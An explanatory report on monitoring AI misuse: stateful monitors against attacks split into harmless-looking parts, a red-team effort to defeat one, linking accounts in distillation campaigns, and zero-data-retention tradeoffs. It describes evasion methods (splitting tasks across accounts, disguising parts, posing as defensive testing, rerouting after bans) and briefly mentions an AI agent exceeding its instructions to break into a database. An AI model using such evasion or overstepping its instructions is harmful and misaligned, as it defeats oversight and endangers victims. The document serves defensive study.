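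The number of past transcripts, *N*, does not appear because each cluster's centre represents all the transcripts in it. Comparing a request with every transcript would take on the order of *dN* operations, and regrouping all the traffic from scratch would take on the order of *dN*². Suppose a service has a million transcripts in 10,000 clusters, with embeddings of 1,000 numbers. Comparing a new request with the centres takes 10 million multiplications, and comparing it with every transcript takes a billion. The number of clusters, *M*, and the memory the monitor needs both grow as users bring new topics, but a thousand more requests on a familiar topic barely change the computation needed per request.

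The latency measurements are consistent with this design. For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to a standard monitor's, and the slow step mainly affected the remaining 1%.

### Results with ten and a hundred times more harmless traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 cybersecurity tasks that an automated attacker had divided among agents in separate accounts. The tasks were training exercises that the researchers treated as forbidden for the test. They hid the attack conversations among harmless ones from coding agents and web chats, at ratios of 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini.

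| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, stricter setting | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, stricter setting | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the same false-positive rate, the stateful monitor caught roughly a quarter of the campaigns that the standard monitor missed. The result in the bottom two rows is more impressive, since the stateful monitor reached 85% recall with fewer than half as many wrongful refusals as the standard one.

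A campaign counts as caught if a single request is refused, so the researchers also counted how many harmful steps an attacker completed before the first refusal. At 100 to 1, the 99th percentile was 25.4 steps for the stateful monitor at its stricter setting and 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Part of this difference reflects the stateful monitor's higher recall, because the measure counts a missed campaign at its full length. Twenty-five steps still give an attacker a lot of help, although the monitor usually triggered a refusal before the most harmful stages.

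The method depends on the parts of a task having something in common. Brown and colleagues argue that they usually do, because all the parts serve the same final goal and their wording retains traces of it. This is plausible for an attack on one computer system, where many of the parts concern the same software, but less plausible for parts as dissimilar as those Clio tends to separate. Magnet could connect such parts only if they came from the same user.

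GPT-4.1 mini is also old and small by the standards of late 2026. A classifier like Alfano and colleagues' would improve the suspicion scores for both monitors. Nobody has tested whether this would shrink the stateful monitor's advantage, because the standard monitor would catch more by itself, or increase it, because the clusters would store better evidence.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

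Brown and colleagues had a six-person red team, including some of the paper's authors, spend two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. The team could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and could clear the monitor's memory and start again. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

The researchers found that related requests could land in neighbouring clusters if their wording differed, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms later. In response, they made the monitor consult a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. They also removed duplicate entries and limited the evidence to the most suspicious of those left.

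During the exercise, the monitor unexpectedly also caught jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, because people who develop them try many variants. The variants ended up in the same clusters even when the red team switched user IDs. The monitor flagged more often as related evidence built up in other sessions, while additional text within one conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens.

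The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which the red team tried to mislead its final judge, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. These are good results given that the red team could see inside the system. But the same exercise shaped the final design, so the results do not measure how well that design would work against a new team. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works hard to disguise the parts of a task can still hide evidence and complete some of the task.

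### False alarms in a large service

At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a million harmless conversations would include 14,700 with a wrongful refusal. Suppose the same traffic also contained 100 attack campaigns. At the recall that Brown and colleagues measured, the stateful monitor would catch about 66 of them and a standard monitor 55, with no increase in the number of honest users refused. But if each caught campaign produced one correct refusal, only about one refusal in 220 would be correct. Reviewing every refusal for five minutes would take more than 1,200 hours.

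For one refusal in ten to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall roughly 25-fold, to about 0.06%, with no loss of recall. Even the figure of 66 campaigns is probably too generous, because misuse is much rarer in this example than in the 100-to-1 test, and the researchers found that the advantage of keeping state shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

The stateful monitor looks better if the provider wants to catch 85% of campaigns. It would wrongly interrupt 43,000 of the million conversations, compared with 90,100 for a standard monitor. But few companies would accept either number for automatic refusals. The stateful monitor is easier to justify for choosing which accounts should get a slower, more accurate check, such as the account summaries Anthropic used for computer-use monitoring.

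The errors also add up for individuals. If they fell at random, a person with 50 harmless conversations a month would have about an even chance of at least one wrongful refusal. But they probably fall more heavily on people whose work resembles the misuse, such as those who defend computer systems. According to the instructions for the monitor's final judge, the test policy can block legitimate security work.

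Magnet has the same problem, but its false alarms are counted per user. It flagged six of 168 harmless histories, a rate of 3.6%, or about 36,000 flagged users per million. Six errors are too few to measure the rate well, and some of those histories were failed attacks, which a provider might want to know about anyway.

### Harmless users also resemble each other

Monitors that compare accounts can also make errors because honest people coordinate too. Students get the same homework, and companies send template prompts from several accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied how much a provider can learn from the requests alone when nothing else links the accounts. Khilar inserted groups of 50 coordinated accounts into real chat logs and looked for accounts whose topics moved together more than those of any harmless group in earlier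 weeks.

The monitor caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%, when tested on 17 weeks of data not used to design it. But the planted accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate. In one series of tests, detection fell from 100% to zero as the planted share fell from 20% to 0.5%. The planted group was still unusual enough to exceed the threshold, but the monitor no longer selected the right accounts to examine.

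Some harmless groups were indistinguishable from the campaigns. When Khilar simulated a customer testing a model from 3 or 10 accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. Ordinary traffic also changed over time, so thresholds meant to produce false alarms in 1% of weeks produced them in 12% of later weeks. A provider would have to keep recalibrating this type of monitor.

The requests in Khilar's campaigns were harmless individually and, apart from their purpose, harmless together. Detection is easier for Brown and colleagues' monitor because it can also use each request's suspicion score, but that advantage disappears when the parts of a task look entirely ordinary. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if honest users ask for the same parts from equally unfamiliar accounts, a provider cannot block more of the attack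 without blocking more of those users, unless it has other evidence of who is behind the accounts.

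## Linking many accounts to one operator

The limit that Sun and colleagues proved applies when a provider can judge accounts only by their requests. Providers usually have other signals too, such as who paid, where the requests came from and when they arrived. These can help link accounts to one operator even when every request is harmless.

### Six signals and their innocent causes

Honest users produce all of the common linking signals too:

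| Signal | What a match suggests | How honest users produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | One person or organisation pays for all the accounts | An employer pays for its staff, or a parent for a family |
| Network address | The requests leave from one building or server | An office, a university or a VPN (a service that relays traffic) gives many people the same address |
| Request metadata, the technical data that accompanies a request | The same person or program prepared the requests | Everyone who uses a popular coding tool sends similar metadata |
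| Timing | One system hands out work to the accounts | People keep office hours, and many automated jobs start on the hour |
| Prompt structure | One script or template produced the prompts | People copy templates from the web, and an app adds the same instructions to every request |
| Infrastructure, such as servers and domains | One operator set up the accounts or relays their traffic | Unrelated customers rent from the same cloud company |

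Anthropic used most of these signals to connect three illicit distillation campaigns to the Chinese AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic then used request metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at the laboratory. The Moonshot metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, and compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

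Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Many honest developers also try a new model on its first day, so a switch like this is weak evidence unless the accounts are already under suspicion. Metadata that matches a named employee is harder to explain innocently, though a name can get into metadata through borrowed software or a shared computer.

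Investigators can sometimes test whether similar behavior by different accounts has an innocent explanation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts on X. One had posted text written with ChatGPT, and the other had spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. Both groups once quoted the same post within a few hours. Ordinary readers might do that with a popular post, so OpenAI checked all the accounts that had quoted it, and every one appeared to be fake. OpenAI was more cautious about an account that posted the same images as an earlier Chinese operation. It called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", which is reasonable because anyone can copy an image.

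Several matches are better than one, but they don't always add up. Suppose that one pair of accounts in 10,000 belongs to the same covert campaign. Suppose also that a shared card is 200 times as common among those pairs as among other pairs, and a shared network address 50 times as common. If the two signals were independent, the odds after both matches would be

1/10,000 × 200 × 50 = 1,

or an even chance. But colleagues whose employer pays for their accounts often work in the same office as well. If nearly all the honest pairs with a shared card also share an address, the second match adds almost nothing, and the odds stay near 200/10,000, or 1 to 50.

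A single honest employer could produce every match in the table, but it would have little reason to register its accounts under the names of dozens of unrelated people. Evidence of concealment, such as false identities or stolen cards, is therefore often more useful than another match.

### How much each account did

The distillation campaigns are the best-documented case of linking because Anthropic has published counts of both accounts and exchanges (an exchange is one request and the model's reply). In February 2026, Anthropic attributed to the three laboratories more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account over the whole period. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Usage per account varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if that means fewer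 than a thousand, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

The Alibaba campaign was larger. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, which carries a Reuters report on a letter from Anthropic, reports more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. In its September threat report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba-affiliated operators from May to July. If both counts are complete, traffic rose from about 640,000 exchanges a day before 5 June to more than 2 million a day afterwards, which is possible because it peaked at nearly 3 million a day. But investigators may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after the letter.

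Spread over the accounts, even these volumes look modest. The table uses Anthropic's counts and attributions:

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June count | 45 days | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | at most about 860 |
| Moonshot, one instance | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |
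| Zhipu (Z.ai), one part of its campaign | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 13 |

These averages assume every account was active throughout. Accounts that Anthropic banned early, or that operators opened late, would have needed more usage per active day to reach the same totals.

An honest programmer can make hundreds of requests in a day, because a coding agent sends a new one after almost every step. If the operators had spread their requests evenly, a limit of 1,000 requests per account per day would have affected none of these campaigns. A limit of 200 would have affected Zhipu, Alibaba at its peak, and many honest programmers, but not the other three rows. Alibaba's operators could also have stayed within that limit at their peak by using 15,000 accounts, fewer than Anthropic had already counted in June. A volume limit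 makes such a campaign more expensive but can't identify it.

Anthropic's February report describes a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that someone is collecting training data.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. They advise providers to compare timing and behaviour across groups of accounts, and to look for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But a company that moves an existing product to a new model might also start at full volume. eSecurity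 Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) warns that large business workloads can produce some of the same signals, and recommends combining account, payment, network and request data.

### What the accused companies have answered

The accused companies have mostly not replied in public. In February, TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three laboratories had responded. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林承志, 2026) says that after the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the companies named in the joint advisory (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun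 and Z.ai) had responded to requests for comment.

In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its Kimi K3 model. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied that such claims "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Some outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). After the September advisory, the ministry again called the allegations unfounded and threatened to retaliate against any measures that followed (MLex, *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

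The ministry's July statement does not address particular accounts or traffic, and the companies' silence is not an admission. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has published its conclusions without the payment records or metadata behind them. In February it also cited industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own services. The advisory adds support but is not fully independent, because it draws partly on what AI companies had already disclosed. The evidence that one operator ran many accounts, and of who that operator was, is probably stronger than the public can verify.

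### An espionage campaign split into ordinary tasks

Illicit distillation requires a lot of traffic, but an espionage campaign can do serious harm with much less. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

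The operators split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and presented the work as defensive testing for a security firm. A real security tester might also ask an agent to inspect a network or test a weakness. The espionage was easier to recognise once investigators put together the steps, from finding valuable databases to collecting passwords and copying private data. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Speed alone would not have exposed the attack, because an agent doing legitimate work could also keep up a pace that no human team could match.

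Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. An early ban can protect the next victim, but it also warns the operators, and investigators may lose evidence about accounts they have not yet found. Waiting for a complete map would have been hard to justify while organisations were under attack.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later compared this group with other attackers, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. The group had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. It still received the maximum risk score of 100, because it had built a system in which Claude chained the techniques together and carried them out largely by itself. An investigator could not have singled the group out by counting techniques, and had to see how one step led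 to the next.

### What 832 banned accounts can tell us

The comparison comes from a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done and matched it to the catalogue, which gave them 13,873 observations. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques. Two-thirds had used it to develop malware, while only 54 had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group.

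These figures describe only the attackers that Anthropic caught. To enter the study, an account had to look bad enough to ban and leave enough detail for the researchers to classify its techniques. An operator who spread a task thinly over many accounts would be less likely to meet either condition. The study also treats each account as one actor, so it could count an operator with ten accounts ten times.

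The selection matters most for the study's main trend, a rise in the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. Hypothetically, better detection alone could produce a rise that large. If Anthropic had caught 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts in the first half, the higher-risk share would have been 33%. If attackers then behaved as before, but new classifiers caught 255 higher-risk accounts and the same number of low-risk ones, the share would have been 56%.

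Guru and colleagues also found more use of techniques that attackers need once they are inside a network, such as listing its user accounts. They take this as a sign that attackers changed their behaviour. They may be right, but classifiers that had become better at spotting these techniques could produce the same increase. The study is useful for deciding which behaviour to look for, but it cannot show what share of misuse Anthropic finds or how fast misuse is growing.

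### Bans and reseller networks

An operator whose account is banned can switch to another, as Alibaba's operators did. Some of the accounts they used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This is typical of reseller networks, which hide the real users by selling access to a model through many accounts the network controls. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The joint advisory describes operators who switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

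Reseller networks can lead a provider into two opposite errors:

- The provider may treat unrelated people as one operator, because their requests share the reseller's payment methods and infrastructure.
- It may fail to connect the requests of one customer, because the reseller spreads them over many accounts.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that intermediaries also obscured metadata about users. A summary or Magnet inventory of each account would then mix several people's work and still miss much of what each person did. Combining all of a reseller's accounts would bring the missing parts together, but it would also merge everyone using them into one very large "user" who seemed to be doing a bit of everything.

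Some people whose requests reached Claude did not know they were using it. Anthropic writes that, in the ten-day Moonshot case, Moonshot forwarded requests from customers of its Kimi model to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. One customer, an engineer working for a large Chinese state-owned company, exposed internal code and working passwords or keys from several companies. A provider that bans such accounts may be right about who controls them, but it would be wrong to blame the account holder for everything people asked. Investigating the accounts can also expose the private data of people who never chose to deal with the provider.

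A laboratory can obtain Claude's outputs without sending a request itself. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. Account data could connect the transcripts to the intermediaries but not to SenseTime, because the sale happened outside Anthropic's service. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software, which may be how Anthropic found out.

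In a case linked to the ShinyHunters criminal group, attackers stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software access a model, and used it against other organisations for about three weeks. The account and payment details would identify the company rather than the attackers. Banning the account would stop the attackers but also cut off an honest customer who might need only a new key.

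### Identity checks and action against organisations

When Anthropic sees signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from a country it does not serve, it can ask users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. These checks add work for each account, so they hinder someone who needs thousands of accounts much more than someone who needs one.

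An identity check also does less damage than a ban when the signals are wrong. A hypothetical service might have a million accounts, 5,000 of them in a fraudulent pool. If its linking signals flag 90% of the pool and 1% of everyone else, they will flag 4,500 fraudulent accounts and 9,950 honest ones. Banning them all would remove more than two honest accounts for every fraudulent one. If the provider asked for identification instead, and 95% of the honest users passed, about 500 would lose access and the others would lose some time and privacy.

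The 95% is a guess, and Anthropic's report gives no figures for how many honest users fail or give up. Some have no suitable document, and others, such as dissidents, may have good reasons not to hand one over. Some groups are also affected more than others, since the routes with stricter checks serve students, small companies and security researchers. Verification can help some of these people. For example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders continue work that its safeguards might otherwise block because attackers do it too, although a user with a verified identity may still have a dishonest purpose.

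Acting against a whole organisation works better than banning individual accounts when those accounts are easy to replace, because the provider can remove a new pool as soon as it links the pool to the same operator. But mistakes are also more serious, since they can cut off every employee of a company that was only a heavy user. Even a correct attribution can affect staff who had nothing to do with the campaign. Anthropic refuses commercial access to companies in China and their foreign subsidiaries, whatever they want to use Claude for. Some customers of reseller networks may therefore be people who want Claude for ordinary work and have no permitted way to get access.

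Anthropic has also adopted a defence against distillers that does not depend on linking accounts correctly. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. Honest customers also see less of the reasoning as a result.

The joint advisory goes further and recommends that providers subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. An open warning would help a distiller get around the measure. But The Next Web points out that every false positive would be an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. A customer wrongly asked for identification can respond or complain, whereas one given a deliberately worse answer may rely on it.

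## Closed models whose provider keeps no logs

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, a provider keeps its account data, which includes most of the signals that link related activity, but does not keep the content of conversations.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that keeping no logs left too little evidence about misuse of their most capable models. Anthropic withdrew zero data retention for those models, and customers objected. Both companies then designed systems that search a customer's stored conversations without letting their own staff read them.

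### During a request and afterwards

Zero data retention (ZDR) has little effect on what a provider can check while it processes a request. A standard monitor can read the text and block the answer. It can often read the earlier conversation too, because OpenAI does not store conversations for ZDR customers, so their software has to resend the earlier messages with each new one. A sequential monitor can reread them all and then discard them. But the customer decides what to send, so an operator can leave out incriminating messages or start a new session.

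Even without logs, the provider may still have the monitor's results. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results for customers with zero data retention so that it can enforce its usage policy. Suppose these results show that 12 of a customer's 400 requests in a month looked moderately like hacking. The customer might be a security firm testing its clients' systems, or an attacker who has split a task across sessions. Reading the 12 requests would probably settle the question, but the provider hasn't kept them.

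Stateful monitors have the same difficulty. The monitor Brown and colleagues built in 2026 stores the most suspicious requests so that a language model can read them alongside a new one, but ZDR rules out storing requests. Magnet would fit better because it records attack components only as a row of ones and zeros, much like a classifier result. A contract might allow the provider to keep that row, but no reviewer could check its entries against the conversations.

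Zero data retention (ZDR) also prevents investigators who learn of a new technique from searching logs for earlier uses of it. They can only watch for later ones. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The attacker's agents could therefore use information from earlier sessions, which a monitor under ZDR could not have done.

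Zero data retention has some exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. It may also hold encrypted fragments of the model's internal calculations for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. Neither exception gives investigators a record they could search for an attack split into parts.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer for specific models when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. It may then keep flagged content and have people read it. But it has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest customers but also gives a dishonest one time to leave. Withdrawing ZDR also doesn't recover anything from before the notice.

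### The life-sciences relay

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a relay that passed life-sciences requests to Claude. Because of zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic's investigators could not see the content. The relay regained access within days of a ban, and the requests Claude refused went to another company's model.

Losing the content of requests is especially harmful in biology because much legitimate research uses the same methods as dangerous work. An investigator may need to compare several requests to tell the two apart. Without them, Anthropic could ban the relay but could hardly assess how much the relay's users had gained.

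The rerouting also divided the evidence between two companies. To Anthropic, a user who accepts a refusal and moves on looks much like an honest biologist blocked by an overcautious filter. The second company received the refused requests, possibly without knowing that Anthropic had refused them. It might have noticed that an unusually high share of one customer's requests were suspicious, but only if it kept enough data to count them.

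### Thirty days of retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. The rule applied on every platform and mainly affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. A business could keep ZDR for older models by using the new ones in a separate workspace.

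Anthropic argued that its classifiers can detect some attacks, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, only by examining many requests together. It later added stolen credentials as an example. If a key normally used for a customer-support tool is suddenly used to send requests about breaking into databases, the provider can recognise the theft most easily by comparing the new requests with the old ones.

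The system deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the limit for flagged content at two years. Anthropic records all human access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

Thirty days of retained text is enough to cover a short campaign, such as the ShinyHunters case, in which criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks. An operator who waits six weeks between the parts of a task would escape a monitor that compares only the retained text, unless the provider also kept a record derived from it for longer.

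The rule would probably not have helped with the life-sciences relay, because all the misuse in Anthropic's report, except for one distillation case, took place on older models. Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and Anthropic also credits its safeguards for the low level of misuse. Still, Anthropic had found little misuse of the new models, so its argument for the rule depended on what they could do for an attacker.

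### What customers stood to lose

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under these terms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, healthcare companies and law firms had trouble adopting it, and that Microsoft restricted its use internally. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic had acknowledged by August that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business if its rivals did not adopt the same rule.

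Customers often owe someone else a legal duty of confidentiality. A law firm holds privileged material, a bank holds information that could move share prices, and a drug company holds safety reports about patients. Rules govern who may see each of these, and a trained reviewer at Anthropic may not be one of those people. Storage alone also creates work, because a business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

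Willing also writes that storing proprietary data violates the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This is too strong as a general claim, because the regulation lets a company use a contractor to store personal data under suitable terms. For many customers the obstacle was probably the cost and risk of arranging those terms, though some may have had duties that no contract with Anthropic could satisfy.

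Keeping logs also collects sensitive data in one place. A hypothetical firm with 200 lawyers, each holding 20 conversations with Claude per working day, would have about 84,000 conversations stored at any time. A provider with thousands of such customers would be an attractive target for attackers. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals who broke into one software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

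Courts can also reach stored data. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made the company keep chat logs that were due for deletion, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it had not kept their data. The best argument for ZDR is that deletion protects the customer even if the provider is later hacked, sued or sold, or changes its mind about what counts as unsafe.

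The case for safety is equally serious, because if a provider misses a cyberattack or a weapons project, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the contract and never agreed to the risk. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) go through an approval process, so they are probably less likely than the general public to misuse a model. But approval does not stop a thief from using an approved customer's key, and in the life-sciences case it did not prevent a relay from operating behind ZDR. Neither company has published the rate of misuse among these customers, which would be the most useful figure for weighing the two sides.

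### Two designs from August and September

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers. Both systems leave conversations in storage the customer controls and let software search them for patterns. OpenAI also has a version that uses its own storage.

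| | 30-day retention | PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where content sits | With Anthropic or a cloud company | In the customer's cloud storage, or encrypted with OpenAI | In the customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can use their own | The customer can use its own, without which OpenAI cannot decrypt the content | The customer |
| What reads it | Automated systems, and approved reviewers in controlled cases | Automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on their own clouds |
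| What the provider's staff receive | Flagged conversations | The category and severity of an alert | No prompts or outputs; Anthropic's announcement did not specify any other signal |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer, which can send content to OpenAI if it appeals | The customer |

A customer that holds the keys still has to let the monitoring software decrypt its conversations. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that both companies promise only that their employees can't see the conversations, not that their systems can't. Customers therefore have to trust that the software reports no more than it should. According to the article, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

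OpenAI has since issued a technical white paper and an implementation guide. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of the guide, explains that PSP writes an encrypted record to the customer's storage only when a safety classifier refers an interaction or a sampling rule selects one. The record lasts 30 days, and the customer must not set the storage to delete it earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record, so it could presumably notice if one went missing.

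This selection may work poorly against task decomposition, since the parts of a divided task are supposed to look harmless. Suppose an operator splits a task into 40 requests. If the classifier refers none of them and the sampling rule picks 1% of traffic, the system has about a 6% chance of storing two or more. If the classifier is sensitive enough to refer one in five, the system will store about eight. How well PSP works against such attacks therefore depends heavily on a threshold that OpenAI chooses, and a lower threshold means storing more of honest customers' work.

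EFS appears to keep more. Anthropic describes automated systems that analyse "a rolling window of traffic" for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which the customer's security staff can feed into their existing monitoring tools. The report contains no prompts or responses.

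Both systems are now in limited use. OpenAI began a phased rollout of PSP to API customers on 22 September. PSP doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, to which ZDR never applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS in late November. It is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow.

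In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Its *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default, including for Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Real-time classifiers still check the exempted traffic, but for some months Anthropic has accepted the gap that it introduced the June rule to close. Either it considers these customers low-risk, or it could not afford to keep refusing them, or both.

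### Who gets the warning

Under EFS, flags go directly to the customer, which works well when the customer is the victim. If EFS had covered the company whose API key the ShinyHunters affiliates stole, its security staff might have learned of the theft early in those three weeks and replaced the key. They would also know better than Anthropic whether an odd burst of requests came from a new project. Direct flags also work well when an AI agent exceeds its instructions and breaks into an internal database, because the customer will want to stop it as much as Anthropic does.

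Warning the customer works badly when the customer is the offender. The studio behind the dating-app network would have been told that its own activity looked suspicious, and could have used the warning to learn what to change. Anthropic reduces this risk by deciding which organisations are eligible, and its enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary zero data retention (ZDR). A careful fraudster could still pass as an ordinary business or buy access from one.

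Under PSP, OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, which gives it an independent basis for deciding on enforcement. But an alert marked "cyber, high" looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from a bank testing its own defences. If OpenAI suspends the bank, the bank can check its own records and choose to share some of them in an appeal. Clearing itself may require an honest customer to disclose confidential material, which a law firm might not be free to do. Because customers choose what to share, a dishonest one could select the records that make it look best.

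Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's June rule differ on who should hold the evidence. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he said OpenAI wants the provider to hold the alert and the customer to hold the case. He added that this makes the customer responsible for investigating. Large banks have staff for such work, but a small company may have nobody who can judge whether a series of requests amounts to an attack.

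### One customer or many

OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that led it to build PSP, and Anthropic writes that effective detection has to correlate activity "across time and accounts". Neither company said in its announcement whether its system can connect different customers. A large business may have thousands of accounts for its staff and software, so a monitor could compare accounts without ever comparing two customers.

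Comparing different customers' requests is harder because each customer's conversations are stored separately, under separate keys. To compare two customers, the monitoring software would have to open both stores and combine the text, or something derived from it. This may be technically possible, since the software can already read each store. But a bank that negotiated to keep its data under its own control would probably object to a system that combined it with a competitor's.

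Comparing only the alerts would be less intrusive but much less informative. Suppose 2,000 customers use such a system and 3% of them produce a serious hacking alert in a given week. Those 60 customers form 1,770 possible pairs. If the same operator is behind both accounts in one pair, the provider couldn't identify that pair from the alerts' category and severity. A shared payment card might identify it, but the provider would again depend on account data, which also produces innocent matches.

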